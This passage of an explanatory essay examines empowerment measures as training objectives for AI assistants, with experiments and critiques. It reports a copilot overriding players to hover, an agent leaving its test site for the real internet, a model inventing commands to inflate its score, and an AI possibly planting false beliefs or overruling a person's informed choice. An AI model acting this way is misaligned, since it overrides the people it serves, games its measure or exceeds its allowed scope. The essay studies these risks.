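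This estimate measures what a pilot acting at random could bring about. It also can't separate the pilot's influence from noise, since gusts of wind would scatter the final positions too. Du and colleagues therefore had to assume that noise is the same everywhere.

Each participant practised alone for 25 games and then played 50 with each of two copilots, without knowing how they differed. Participants landed successfully 33% of the time with the copilot trained on empowerment and 17% with the one trained only on the ordinary reward. They also said the empowerment copilot made parts of the task easier. They rated their control over the craft at 4.7 out of 7 with it and 3.6 with the other, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of questions asked. Several comments suggested that the empowerment copilot made the craft steadier but less responsive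 to the sideways thrusters. Participants may have lost some control over single movements while gaining control over where they ended up.

The craft can land successfully without the pilot choosing to land. In simulations, the empowerment copilot landed it about 10% of the time for a pilot that never touched the controls, compared with 6% for the ordinary copilot.

The weight c had to be small. When it was too large, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, sometimes preventing any landing. A craft on the ground has few options, and Salge and his co-authors had warned that such an agent would avoid states like that.

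Du and colleagues say that their method preserves a person's autonomy, but they mean roughly that she can still reach any state she likes. The copilot would help the manipulated chooser just as it would help anyone else.

### Estimating influence from experience

Random simulations work less well as tasks grow. When Myers and colleagues added more blocks to the grid in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Du's method did worse than an assistant that moved at random. They trained their own assistant on effective empowerment, which depends on how the person in fact acts, and estimated it from recorded experience:

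1. The computer records a state of the world, the actions that the person and the assistant took in it, and a state from some later time.
2. One neural network turns the first state and both actions into a list of numbers. A second does the same without the person's action, and a third turns the later state into a list of the same length.
3. The computer mixes up later states from many records and adjusts the networks until each starting point matches its own later state better than the others.
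4. The computer subtracts the match without the person's action from the match with it.

Apart from a constant that makes no difference to training, the result estimates

log [ P(s⁺ | s, a) / P(s⁺ | s) ]

This is how much more likely the later state s⁺ is once you know the person's action a. The assistant receives it as a reward, and its average is the mutual information between the person's actions and later states. Suppose a woman in the four-button room presses each button equally often. The blue lamp has a probability of 1/4 if you don't know which button she pressed and 1 if you know she pressed the third, so the ratio is 4 and its logarithm is 2 bits. The calculation doesn't use her reason for pressing the button.

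Myers and colleagues tested the assistant in Overcooked, a video game in which two players share a kitchen. The other cook was a program trained to imitate a human player. The table shows average scores for this assistant and for one designed to infer the cook's reward.

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | Du and colleagues' method | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |
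| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |

In the cramped room, the new method scored 91 and reward inference scored 39. Most of that gap comes from how badly reward inference did, since an assistant acting at random scored 69. The new method still had the highest score in all three kitchens.

In the coordination ring, the assistant waited for the cook to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another to the same pot, although a different pot was nearly full. Following the cook helps if the cook has a plan, but it compounds the error if the cook chose the empty pot by mistake.

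### What the reward theorem assumes

The theorem that Myers and colleagues proved relates effective empowerment, 𝓔, to the average reward J that a person obtains:

√𝓔 ≤ (β/e) × J

Here e is about 2.718, and β describes how closely her choices follow her reward. If 𝓔 is high, J can't be very low. Besides evenly spread goals, the theorem assumes that every state is reachable, that the calculation looks very far ahead, and that the person chooses each action with a probability proportional to

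exp(β × Q(a))

where Q(a) is the total reward that action a can be expected to bring. If β is large, she nearly always takes the best action. If β is 0, she acts at random.

The proof depends on how much a person's actions reveal about her goal. The direct effect of any single action eventually wears off, so an action carries information about the distant future only because it is a clue to what she wants and will keep pursuing. Her actions therefore can't carry more information about the distant future than they carry about her goal. Myers and colleagues then show that her actions can reveal much about her goal only if they bring her more reward than random actions would.

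The coin-flipper's presses carry no information about which lamp she wants, so this argument gives her no guarantee. The theorem requires β to be above 0, and it can't simply be extended to her because the inequality would be false for a single press, where her effective empowerment is 2 bits and the right-hand side is 0.

The theorem also assumes that people largely understand what their actions do, because Q(a) is the reward an action really leads to, not the reward the person imagines. This excludes the uninformed chooser, whose presses are as unrelated to her wishes as the coin-flipper's. It also excludes the misinformed chooser, who always presses a wrong button, whereas the formula makes better actions more likely. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that raising effective empowerment will help people who don't already know, apart from random errors, what their actions do.

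Another of the paper's mathematical remarks holds only in a special case. For each action, let D(a) be the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how different two probability distributions are, between the outcomes that follow the action and the average outcomes under the person's behaviour. Myers and colleagues equate mutual information with the largest of these distances. In general, it is their average, weighted by how often she takes each action:

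I(A; S′) = Σ p(a) D(a)

If she presses the four buttons with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the distances are 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits. Their weighted average is 1.75 bits, as before, but the largest is 3. The average and largest distances are equal when she acts in the way that achieves capacity, because every button she uses then has the same distance. Here, that means pressing all four equally often, which makes each distance 2 bits. The training method uses the average, so the mistake doesn't affect the experiments.

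### Choosing to have fewer options

Myers and colleagues worry that maximising empowerment may conflict with what a person wants. Their example is a family that decides to have a child. The parents will have far fewer choices of where to go on holiday, but nobody wants an assistant to stop them from having children for that reason.

Hovering over the landing site instead of landing is a small example of the same problem. Giving up alternatives is part of many important choices, such as getting married, taking a job or buying a house. The parents may have thought for years about what they would lose and understood it exactly. Someone else might lose the same holidays because she signed a contract she hadn't read. If she and the parents have the same options and habits afterwards, the formal measure treats their losses as equal.

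A designer could weaken the conflict by measuring empowerment over a longer period, since having a child also opens up possibilities. The designer could also give empowerment a small weight, as Du and colleagues did, but this works only if something else in the assistant's training represents what the person wants. Myers and colleagues had hoped to avoid inferring that.

### Completing predictable text

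The first language model trained this way and tested with real users was a coding assistant. Coding assistants often suggest a large block of code that begins well but then relies on a wrong assumption, which the programmer has to find and fix. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to complete code while the next part is predictable and then stop.

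Their rule applies to existing programs. The computer cuts a program at a random point and asks a language model how probable the rest is, one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, such as a word or part of one. The training example is the longest continuation for which

−log₂ P(continuation | text so far) < η

The researchers choose the threshold η. In the simulations they set it to 0.32, so the whole continuation had to have a probability above about 80%. Suppose the next four tokens have probabilities of 99%, 97%, 95% and 50%. The first three together have a probability of about 91%, and all four about 46%, so the example ends after the third token.

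The researchers used solutions to 4,138 programming problems. Another language model, Gemma, had written these solutions as a stand-in for human programmers. They then tested the assistants with simulated programmers on 554 new problems.

Ellis and colleagues report that their method raised the simulated programmers' success rate by an average of 192% over a baseline assistant trained on ordinary continuations. The gains in their detailed results are mostly smaller. With Gemma as the programmer, success rates were 7% to 9% with assistants trained on the next 20 tokens and 17% to 18% with the new assistants. The gain closest to 192% came from a single pairing with a different simulated programmer, whose success rate rose from 9.7% to 28.2%. In another pairing, the success rate with the new assistant was 21.8%, barely above the 19.8% with an untrained assistant limited to ten tokens. The abstract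 of the 2026 conference version of *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* omits the 192% figure.

Eighteen people also took part in an experiment. Each worked on a programming problem alone for 25 minutes and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order. The comparison assistant was the same language model without the new training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

| | Trained to empower | Comparison |
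|---|---|---|
| Participants who would most enjoy using it | 78% | 22% |
| Participants who found it more relevant | 61% | 39% |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Participants accepted the new assistant's suggestions at a 31% higher rate, but because it made fewer, each person accepted only about 17, compared with about 21 from the other assistant. The difference in relevance could easily be due to chance. The researchers think people like an assistant that does the easy parts and leaves them the interesting work. But the experiment can't rule out that participants simply preferred shorter and less frequent interruptions.

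### Unpredictable steps and decisions

Ellis and colleagues want an assistant to step aside when a person has an important decision to make, and they find such points by how unpredictable the person's next action is. The justification is that effective empowerment can't exceed the uncertainty about what the person will do next (the entropy limit). A high limit doesn't guarantee high influence. But text that a programmer types normally stays in the file, so the later file shows what she typed, and her effective empowerment then equals the limit.

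A slip therefore counts as much as a decision. A programmer's typo is hard to predict and changes the program. Many deliberate steps are also hard to predict but matter to no one, such as whether to call a variable "total" or "result". Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser call this picking rather than choosing.

Predictability also depends on what information the predictor has. The researchers deliberately gave the language model that judged the text only the code so far, not the problem. The model might therefore rate a line as unpredictable even if it was the only correct way to continue.

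Important decisions can also be easy to predict. Most people who reach the last page of a consent form probably sign it, so a model trained on completed forms would predict a signature. But the patient's own decision matters there, so skipping it would be a serious mistake even if the prediction were right.

For code, the rule is still a sensible approximation. Repetitive code is usually predictable and unimportant, and a programmer can reject any suggestion. This protection would be weaker if an assistant took predictable actions automatically, another use that Ellis and colleagues propose. In the four-button room, it would light the red lamp for the single-minded chooser, who would get what she wants but lose the occasion to change her mind. It couldn't predict the coin-flipper or the uninformed chooser, so it would leave every press to them.

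### AI models as the agents

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, used the measure to assess AI models instead of the people they help. They wanted a test of general ability that didn't require writing hundreds of tasks. Their method resembles that of Myers and colleagues but works on text, and it treats "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" as nearly the same state.

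The results support a link between agents' effective empowerment and their success at tasks. When agents could no longer reason in writing before each move in a grid puzzle, their effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits, and they did worse at the puzzle. In a web browsing test, models with higher effective empowerment scores did better in three of four kinds of task, with rank correlations from 0.83 to 0.94, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The fourth, online shopping, showed no such relationship, perhaps because the hard part was reasoning about prices rather than navigating the site.

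The exceptions resemble the imaginary choosers. One model often left the test version of Reddit for the real internet, where it raised its score by reaching many different pages but didn't complete its tasks. In a customer-service test set in a shop, the smallest model had the highest score because it invented commands, and different ones produced different error messages. All the models failed at least 93% of these tasks. Like the uninformed chooser, the smallest model had varied and traceable effects but couldn't reliably get the result it needed.

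Song and colleagues also had agents look for a hidden username and password before they could manage an online shop. Typing valid details scored an average of 0.27 bits, and typing invalid ones about −0.09. True mutual information can't be negative, so the second figure reflects error in the estimate. The score was higher when an agent gained access to much more of the site. It would be just as high for an agent that had guessed the password, as Maisy might guess the combination of her safe.

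### Effects on other people

Helping one person can reduce what another can do. Yang and colleagues studied this in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* by adding a bystander to small simulated grids. They compared the bystander's effective empowerment under a trained assistant and under one that acted at random.

Depending on the assistant's powers, the bystander lost influence in 27% to 56% of the layouts when the assistant was trained to empower the user, and in 49% to 96% when it was trained to infer the user's goal. The highest figure came from goal-inferring assistants that could freeze the bystander in place. Other assistants stood on the square the bystander was trying to reach, or left the bystander trapped in a corner because moving the block would not have helped the user.

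The researchers then trained an assistant to raise the sum of both people's empowerment. Of the 106 layouts where the bystander had lost influence, this raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached fewer goals.

### Whether people understood their options

None of these experiments tested whether people understood their options better. Myers and Yang used programs in place of people, and Song's agents were the AI models themselves. Du and colleagues asked real players about control, help and performance. Ellis and colleagues asked programmers which assistant was more relevant, which made them delete more, and which they would enjoy using. The players and programmers had also practised or worked on the problem before getting an assistant, so they already knew roughly what they were trying to do and how.

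Training on effective empowerment may discourage explanation. Suppose an assistant could label the buttons for the uninformed chooser. If she wants each lamp equally often, her effective empowerment is 2 bits with or without labels. If she always wants the red lamp, labels reduce it from 2 bits to 0, although she now always gets the red lamp. In a single-press task, the assistant would therefore gain no reward by labelling the buttons in the first case and would lose reward in the second.

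A researcher could test understanding directly by asking people, before and after they use an assistant, what each available action would do. Emanuel and colleagues' quiz on consent forms could serve as a model. In Lunar Lander, the researcher could ask players where the craft will go if they fire the left thruster now. A final round without the copilot would show whether players had learned to control the craft themselves.

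## Can the measure be changed so that only understood choices count?

The formal measure gives the coin-flipper and the uninformed chooser the top score because it only compares actions with outcomes. One way to repair it is to add what the person wanted to the formula.

### Wishes and noise

Let G be the lamp a woman wants, A the button she presses and S′ the lamp that comes on. You can add up what her wish and her press together tell you about the lamp in either order:

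I(G, A; S′) = I(G; S′) + I(A; S′ | G)

I(G, A; S′) = I(A; S′) + I(G; S′ | A)

Here I(A; S′ | G) is what her press tells you about the lamp when you already know her wish, and I(G; S′ | A) is what her wish tells you when you already know her press. If her wish affects the lamp only through the button, I(G; S′ | A) is 0, because someone who knows which button went down learns nothing more about the lamp by asking what she wanted. Setting the two sums equal then gives

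I(A; S′) = I(G; S′) + I(A; S′ | G)

Part of her influence on the lamp therefore reflects her wishes, and the rest is noise with respect to them. The table shows this split for the six choosers, assuming that all except the single-minded one want each lamp equally often.

| | Total influence | Carries her wishes | Noise | Gets the lamp she wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed chooser | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits | Always |
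| Coin-flipper | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits | One time in four |
| Uninformed chooser | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits | One time in four |
| Misinformed chooser | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits | Never |
| Single-minded chooser | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | Always |
| Manipulated chooser | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits | Always |

Counting only the influence that reflects a person's wishes separates the informed chooser from the coin-flipper, and it also works for someone who does some of each. If a woman follows her wish on half her presses and a coin on the other half, about 0.45 bits of her influence reflect her wishes and 1.55 bits are noise.

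The misinformed chooser still gets the full score. Each of her wishes always leads to the same wrong lamp, so an observer who knew the labels could work out from the lamp what she had wanted. The uninformed chooser could get the same score by following a private rule, such as pressing the leftmost button whenever she wants red. She would know no more than before, and if she chose the rule blindly, she could expect it to be right for only one lamp in four. The single-minded chooser scores zero, because wishes that never vary cannot carry information.

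The manipulated chooser's row is identical to the informed chooser's. An analyst who knew about the hypnotist could record which wish he planted, split the influence again, and find that the full 2 bits reflect the hypnotist's choice. But the same calculation would trace a woman's influence to the weather if she always wanted the yellow lamp on rainy days. The calculation can trace a wish only to a source the analyst already suspects, and it can't determine whether that source makes the wish any less the chooser's own.

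### The chance of attaining a goal

To separate an informed chooser from a misinformed one, a measure has to compare the outcome with the wish, not just correlate the two. Jobst Heitzig, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and Ram Potham, an independent researcher, have developed such a measure as an objective for AI systems. Their 2025 paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, describes a person's power as, in effect, the number of different goals she could achieve. Their 2026 paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derives a revised version of the measure from axioms.

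A goal g in this theory is a set of states of the world in which the person would have what she wanted. Her capability for g, written C(g), is 1 if the world is already in one of those states. Otherwise it is

C(g) = γ × E[C′(g)]

where C′(g) is her capability one step later, E is the average over what might happen, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later success count for less. If everything ends without the goal being met, C(g) is 0. The average depends on a model of how she would act *if g were her goal*. Apart from the discount, C(g) is simply the probability that she would get what she wanted.

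Her power is then

W = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

where the sum runs over every goal she might have, and the exponent ζ (zeta) determines how much reliability matters.

The axioms behind the formula for W mostly come from welfare economics. Under them, all goals count equally. Becoming more capable of attaining any goal increases a person's power, and adding a goal she has no chance of attaining changes nothing. Delaying all her goals equally never changes which of two situations gives her more power. If her life divides into two parts that don't affect each other, her total power is the sum of her power in each.

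Heitzig and Potham also adopt the axiom that a person's power increases when capability moves from a goal she is less likely to attain to one she is more likely to attain. This reverses welfare economists' usual preference for moving income from rich to poor, and it requires ζ to be above 1. Suppose one person can choose between two certain outcomes, and another between two coin tosses, each with its own pair of possible outcomes. Both have a capacity empowerment of 1 bit. With ζ = 2, W is 1 bit for the first person and 0 for the second, because 4 × (1/2)² is 1 and its logarithm is 0.

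To compare W with capacity, Heitzig and Potham set ζ to 1, treat each final outcome as a separate goal, and assume a perfectly rational person who chooses once. They prove that W is then at least as large as the capacity. For the faulty OK and Cancel buttons described earlier, the capacity is about 0.76 bits, while W is log₂(1 + 0.9), or about 0.93.

### The six choosers again

The table gives W for a single press without discounting. In the two columns headed "lamps only", the possible goals are the four lamps.

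| | Chance of getting each lamp if she wanted it | Lamps only, ζ = 1 | Lamps only, ζ = 2 | With a goal already met, ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed, single-minded and manipulated choosers | 1 | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2.32 bits |
| Coin-flipper and uninformed chooser | 1/4 | 0 bits | −2 bits | 0.32 bits |
| Misinformed chooser | 0 | Minus infinity | Minus infinity | 0 bits |

This is much closer to everyday empowerment than the split into wishes and noise. The single-minded chooser now has full power, because she would light another lamp if she wanted one. If a compulsion made her press the red lamp's button whatever she wanted, her score with lamps only would be 0. W therefore separates a settled taste from a compulsion, as Bavetta and Guala's "autonomy freedom" does.

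The negative numbers come from the list of goals. With ζ = 2, each chance is squared before adding, so four chances of one in four add up to only a quarter, and the logarithm of a number below 1 is negative. The misinformed chooser's chances add up to zero, which has no finite logarithm. Heitzig and Potham prevent this with their coverage axiom, which requires every possible state of the world, including the present one, to satisfy at least one goal. The last column of the table meets it by adding the goal that all the lamps stay dark, which is true before anyone presses anything. This goal's capability is 1, so the sum is at least 1 and W is at least 0.

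The 2025 version had a weaker condition, that every possible course of events must fulfil some goal. Heitzig and Potham accepted that power could be negative, but thought this condition would at least keep it finite. It does keep power finite for someone who occasionally presses a wrong button at random, because every lamp then has some chance of being lit. The condition fails for the misinformed chooser because she never lights the lamp she is trying to light, even though any lamp she lights is one she might have wanted.

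Coverage also weakens one of the reasons for choosing ζ = 2. When chance alone selects one of k outcomes, W without coverage is (1 − ζ) × log₂ k. Heitzig and Potham find it natural for this to be as far below zero as complete control is above it, which happens only when ζ = 2. But with coverage, power never goes below zero, so the symmetry disappears. They give other reasons, mainly that ζ = 2 simplifies the mathematics.

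The coin-flipper's score is the most debatable. She knows what every button does and could put the coin away. She scores no higher than the uninformed chooser only because, in the model of her behaviour, she tosses the coin regardless of what she wants. If the analyst assumed that she would stop tossing whenever she cared enough about a lamp, her score would equal the informed chooser's. Capacity avoids this question because it doesn't depend on how she behaves.

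The manipulated chooser still has the same W as the informed one. W adds up all the goals she might have, regardless of which she has now, so planting a wish in her doesn't change W. An AI trained to increase W would have no direct reason either to change what she wants or to leave it alone.

### Mistakes and limited reasoning

People also make mistakes when they know what they want. In the 2025 model, a person acts from habit some of the time. Otherwise she follows the same kind of rule as in Myers and colleagues' theorem, where a larger β means fewer mistakes. If exactly one of k options would achieve her goal, the rule gives her a probability of choosing it equal to

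e^β / (e^β + k − 1)

The table uses β = 2 and ζ = 2, and again leaves out discounting and goals already met.

| Number of options | Chance of choosing the right one | Capacity | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 1 bit | 0.63 bits |
| 6 | 60% | 2.58 bits | 1.09 bits |
| 20 | 28% | 4.32 bits | 0.65 bits |

Capacity keeps rising as options are added, but W peaks at six options. Heitzig and Potham show that W is highest at about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options, and conclude that an AI guided by W would avoid overwhelming people with choices.

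The AI would also sometimes ask people to confirm an order. Suppose a person gives the wrong answer one time in ten, and each exchange reduces the value of success by 1%. If the AI obeys at once, her capability is about 0.89. If it asks her to confirm and starts again when her answers disagree, her capability rises to 0.96. Asking for a second confirmation lowers it slightly, because the added delay and chances to make a mistake outweigh the benefit of catching more errors.

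False beliefs need a different treatment from random slips. Heitzig and Potham use a person's own estimate of her chances to calculate what she would do, and then calculate her power from what would really happen. They also assume that she expects the worst from the AI unless it has committed to a certain behavior. They make this assumption to give the AI a reason to label its buttons and keep to the labels, and they don't claim that people are really so suspicious.

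If an AI operates the lamps but has promised nothing about what any button will do, the woman presses at random, and her power is 0 with lamps only and ζ = 1. Once the AI commits to a label for each button, her power is 2 bits. This is a clear improvement on effective empowerment, because an assistant trained on that measure would gain nothing by labelling the buttons in a single-press task.

But W rewards understanding only when it helps people reach their goals. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that an AI might give people false beliefs about one another if the truth would make their goals harder to attain. For example, it might persuade each of two distrustful neighbours that the other is certain to cooperate, so that both do. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the AI for any gap between people's beliefs about how others behave and its own model of that behaviour. That would make true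 belief a separate requirement, because power as they define it does not guarantee that people's beliefs are true.

### Actions that depend on what a person observes

Another approach leaves goals out and measures how far an agent's observations influence its later actions. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, call this plasticity. It is empowerment with the direction of influence reversed.

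Ordinary mutual information has no direction, so Abel and colleagues start from *directed information*, which the information theorist James Massey introduced in 1990. When the agent acts first, the directed information from observations O to actions A is

Σ I(O₁, …, Oₜ₋₁; Aₜ | A₁, …, Aₜ₋₁)

Each term in the formula is the information that the agent's earlier observations give about its next action, beyond what its earlier actions give. Abel and colleagues extend the formula so it can compare any two stretches of time. An agent's plasticity is the largest value the formula gives for it in any of the environments under consideration.

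Suppose a room has two buttons and two lamps, and somebody tosses a coin to decide which button lights which lamp. A woman who wants the red lamp presses the left button. She presses left again if the red lamp comes on, and right if the blue one does. Her second press depends entirely on what she saw, so her plasticity over the two presses is 1 bit. A woman who ignores the lamps and picks her second button at random has a plasticity of 0.

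Abel and colleagues prove that plasticity is always zero for agents that ignore their observations, whether they always do the same thing, follow a fixed schedule or act at random. Hadi's *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment (David Abel)* describes a talk in which Abel, a researcher at Google DeepMind, presented simulations of a learning program choosing between two slot machines. The program's plasticity fell as its choices became more random, reaching zero when they were completely random. The psychologist Alison Gopnik found this surprising, since trying things at random is a form of exploration. Abel answered that exploring well takes empowerment to produce varied results, then plasticity to respond to them.

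Plasticity can therefore distinguish an uninformed chooser who learns from one who never does. It would also identify a misinformed chooser who keeps trusting her labels while the wrong lamps come on. But in the original four-button room, where the wiring never changes, the informed chooser and the coin-flipper both score 0. Abel and colleagues show that every agent has zero plasticity in a fully predictable environment, because its observations add no information beyond its actions. They suggest measuring how observations affect an agent's beliefs or memory instead of its actions, which would require looking inside the agent.

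The coin-flipper's score also depends on where her randomness comes from. If she picks at random in her head, her plasticity is 0. If she tosses a real coin twice and looks at the results, those observations completely determine her press, so her plasticity is 2 bits per press, all of it from responding to the coin.

It wouldn't make sense to demand as much plasticity as possible either. Abel and colleagues prove that an agent can't have maximum empowerment and maximum plasticity over the same pair of time intervals. They illustrate this with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a lever and a light. At one end of the row, the light changes at random whatever the mouse does, so the mouse has the most to learn but no control. At the other end, the lever controls the light completely, so the mouse has the most control but nothing left to learn. Abel and colleagues suggest the modest requirement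 that something is an agent only if its empowerment and plasticity are both above zero. As Abel agreed in the discussion that Hadi reports, this leaves out goals and the agent's internal model of the world.

### Acting differently if the consequences were different

The room's fixed wiring is less of a problem if we ask what a person would do if somebody changed it. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose that agents are systems that would adapt how they act if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not adjust if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets a price to maximise its profit would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to cost.

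Kenton and colleagues' main example is a mouse on ice, with one square to its left and another to its right. When it chooses a square, it gets there 75% of the time and otherwise slips to the other one. The cheese is on the right with 90% probability, so the mouse goes right. If the experimenters reduce that probability to 10% and the mouse has a chance to learn of the change, it goes left. From many such experiments, they can work out which parts of a system are decisions and what those decisions are for.

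The mouse has to be aware of the change. If an experimenter secretly rewired the four-button room, even the informed chooser would be fooled on her next press. Suppose instead that the experimenter tells each woman exactly how the room has been rewired.

The informed, single-minded and manipulated choosers would all switch to the new button for the lamp they want. The single-minded chooser does better here than under effective empowerment, because her unvarying presses turn out to have an aim. The passenger thrown against the buttons by the waves would carry on as before, and so would the coin-flipper if each result of the toss stands for a *button*. But if each result stands for a *lamp*, she would look up the new button for it, and would count as an agent whose aim is to obey the coin.

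The uninformed and misinformed choosers would also pass, because telling them about the new wiring gives them the knowledge they lacked. This is reasonable for a test of agency, since both were already trying to light a particular lamp. But the test is too easy to pass as a measure of everyday empowerment, because it shows what they would do if informed, not what they can do now.

Whether a simple machine counts as an agent depends on how much of the system we include. If somebody altered a heater so that it cooled the room, the existing thermostat would still switch it on in the cold, but its designers would have built a different thermostat had they known. Kenton and colleagues therefore say that the thermostat alone is not an agent, but that the thermostat together with the process that created it is. By similar reasoning, the manipulated chooser and her hypnotist could count as one system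 that adapts to the hypnotist's aims. The test would reveal this only if the experimenter knew about the hypnotist, changed what he stood to gain from each lamp, and watched whether her wishes changed.

### Models of the person

Each of these repairs gives up some of the generality that Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv wanted. Separating wishes from noise requires a record of what the person wanted. W requires a list of possible goals and a prediction of what she would do about each. Plasticity requires deciding what counts as an observation, and the test of changed consequences requires someone to tell her about the change and see what she does.

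The result depends on which goals the analyst lists. Since a goal is a set of states, "the red lamp or the blue lamp" can be a goal. If the analyst includes every such combination of the four lamps, there are 15 goals. With ζ = 1 and no goals already met, the uninformed chooser's power then rises from 0 to 3 bits, because many of the goals are easy to attain by luck. The informed chooser has about 3.9 bits. Heitzig and Potham warn that an analyst can distort or manipulate the result by dividing some goals more finely than others. They discuss making each state of the world its own goal, but the result then depends on how finely the model divides the world into states.

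Errors in the model of behaviour could do more harm, because an AI would act on them. If an AI mistook the person with β = 2 for someone with β = 1, it would follow the formula for the best menu and offer her two options instead of six, and her power would be 0.63 bits instead of 1.09. She might never find out what it had left off the menu. Heitzig and Potham recommend that an AI increase W only moderately, partly because its model may be wrong, and they call for independent attempts to find failures in the whole approach.

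### Cannell's defence of the simpler measure

Jacob Cannell, who runs a startup and writes about AI and neuroscience, thinks an AI could do without most of this detail. *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (Cannell, 2022) starts from the idea that more health, wealth, knowledge and influence make nearly any long-term aim easier to achieve. An AI that increased people's options would therefore serve their long-term values without having to learn them. Cannell adds that a small error in a model of people's values would grow the further ahead the AI planned, because values change over time, and that the desire for options is the part least likely to change.

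The "almost" in his title allows for pleasures that use up options, such as an expensive meal eaten alone. He would have the AI learn what people want in these cases and rely on empowerment for the long term.

Steven Byrnes replied in *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* (2022) that power is worth having because of what people do with it. He argues that an AI that wanted people to be as powerful as possible would not want them to "cash in" their power for friendship, beauty or fun, and would prefer that they didn't want to. It might replace friendship with a system of automatic contracts that produced more cooperation, and remove the feelings that went with friendship. Cannell answered that an AI could avoid this by learning people's short-term wishes and how they weigh the present against the future, and by changing people as little as possible. This is a sensible reply, but it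 needs part of the model of human wishes that empowerment was supposed to make unnecessary.

Commenters on Cannell's essay raised cases in which a person knowingly gives up her options. A protester may volunteer to be tied to a tree, and someone who has lived for centuries may decide she has had enough and wants to die. Cannell replied that a properly aligned AI would prevent suicide, because suffering usually causes the wish to die and most people would rather end the suffering. Another commenter pointed out that several countries allow euthanasia. Cannell's argument is strong where an illness has produced the wish and treatment could remove it. It doesn't cover a person whose decision is informed and settled, and an AI that maximised her options would still overrule her.

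Another commenter's example is in effect a much larger version of the four-button room. An AI puts a person in front of a box that scrambles whatever she types and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. Different keystrokes lead to different universes, so her capacity is enormous, but she has no idea which keystrokes would produce a universe she would like. This would add very little to W, because her chance of attaining any particular goal would be tiny.

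Cannell had already raised a problem similar to Garnett's point about bank passwords. The simple formula treats anyone who can type as owning billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. He suggests counting only the actions a person could realistically work out how to take, which would also exclude Maisy's safe. The AI would then need a model of what each person knows and can figure out. Cannell doesn't regard this as a requirement specific to helping people, since an AI seeking power for itself would need a similar model of its own abilities.
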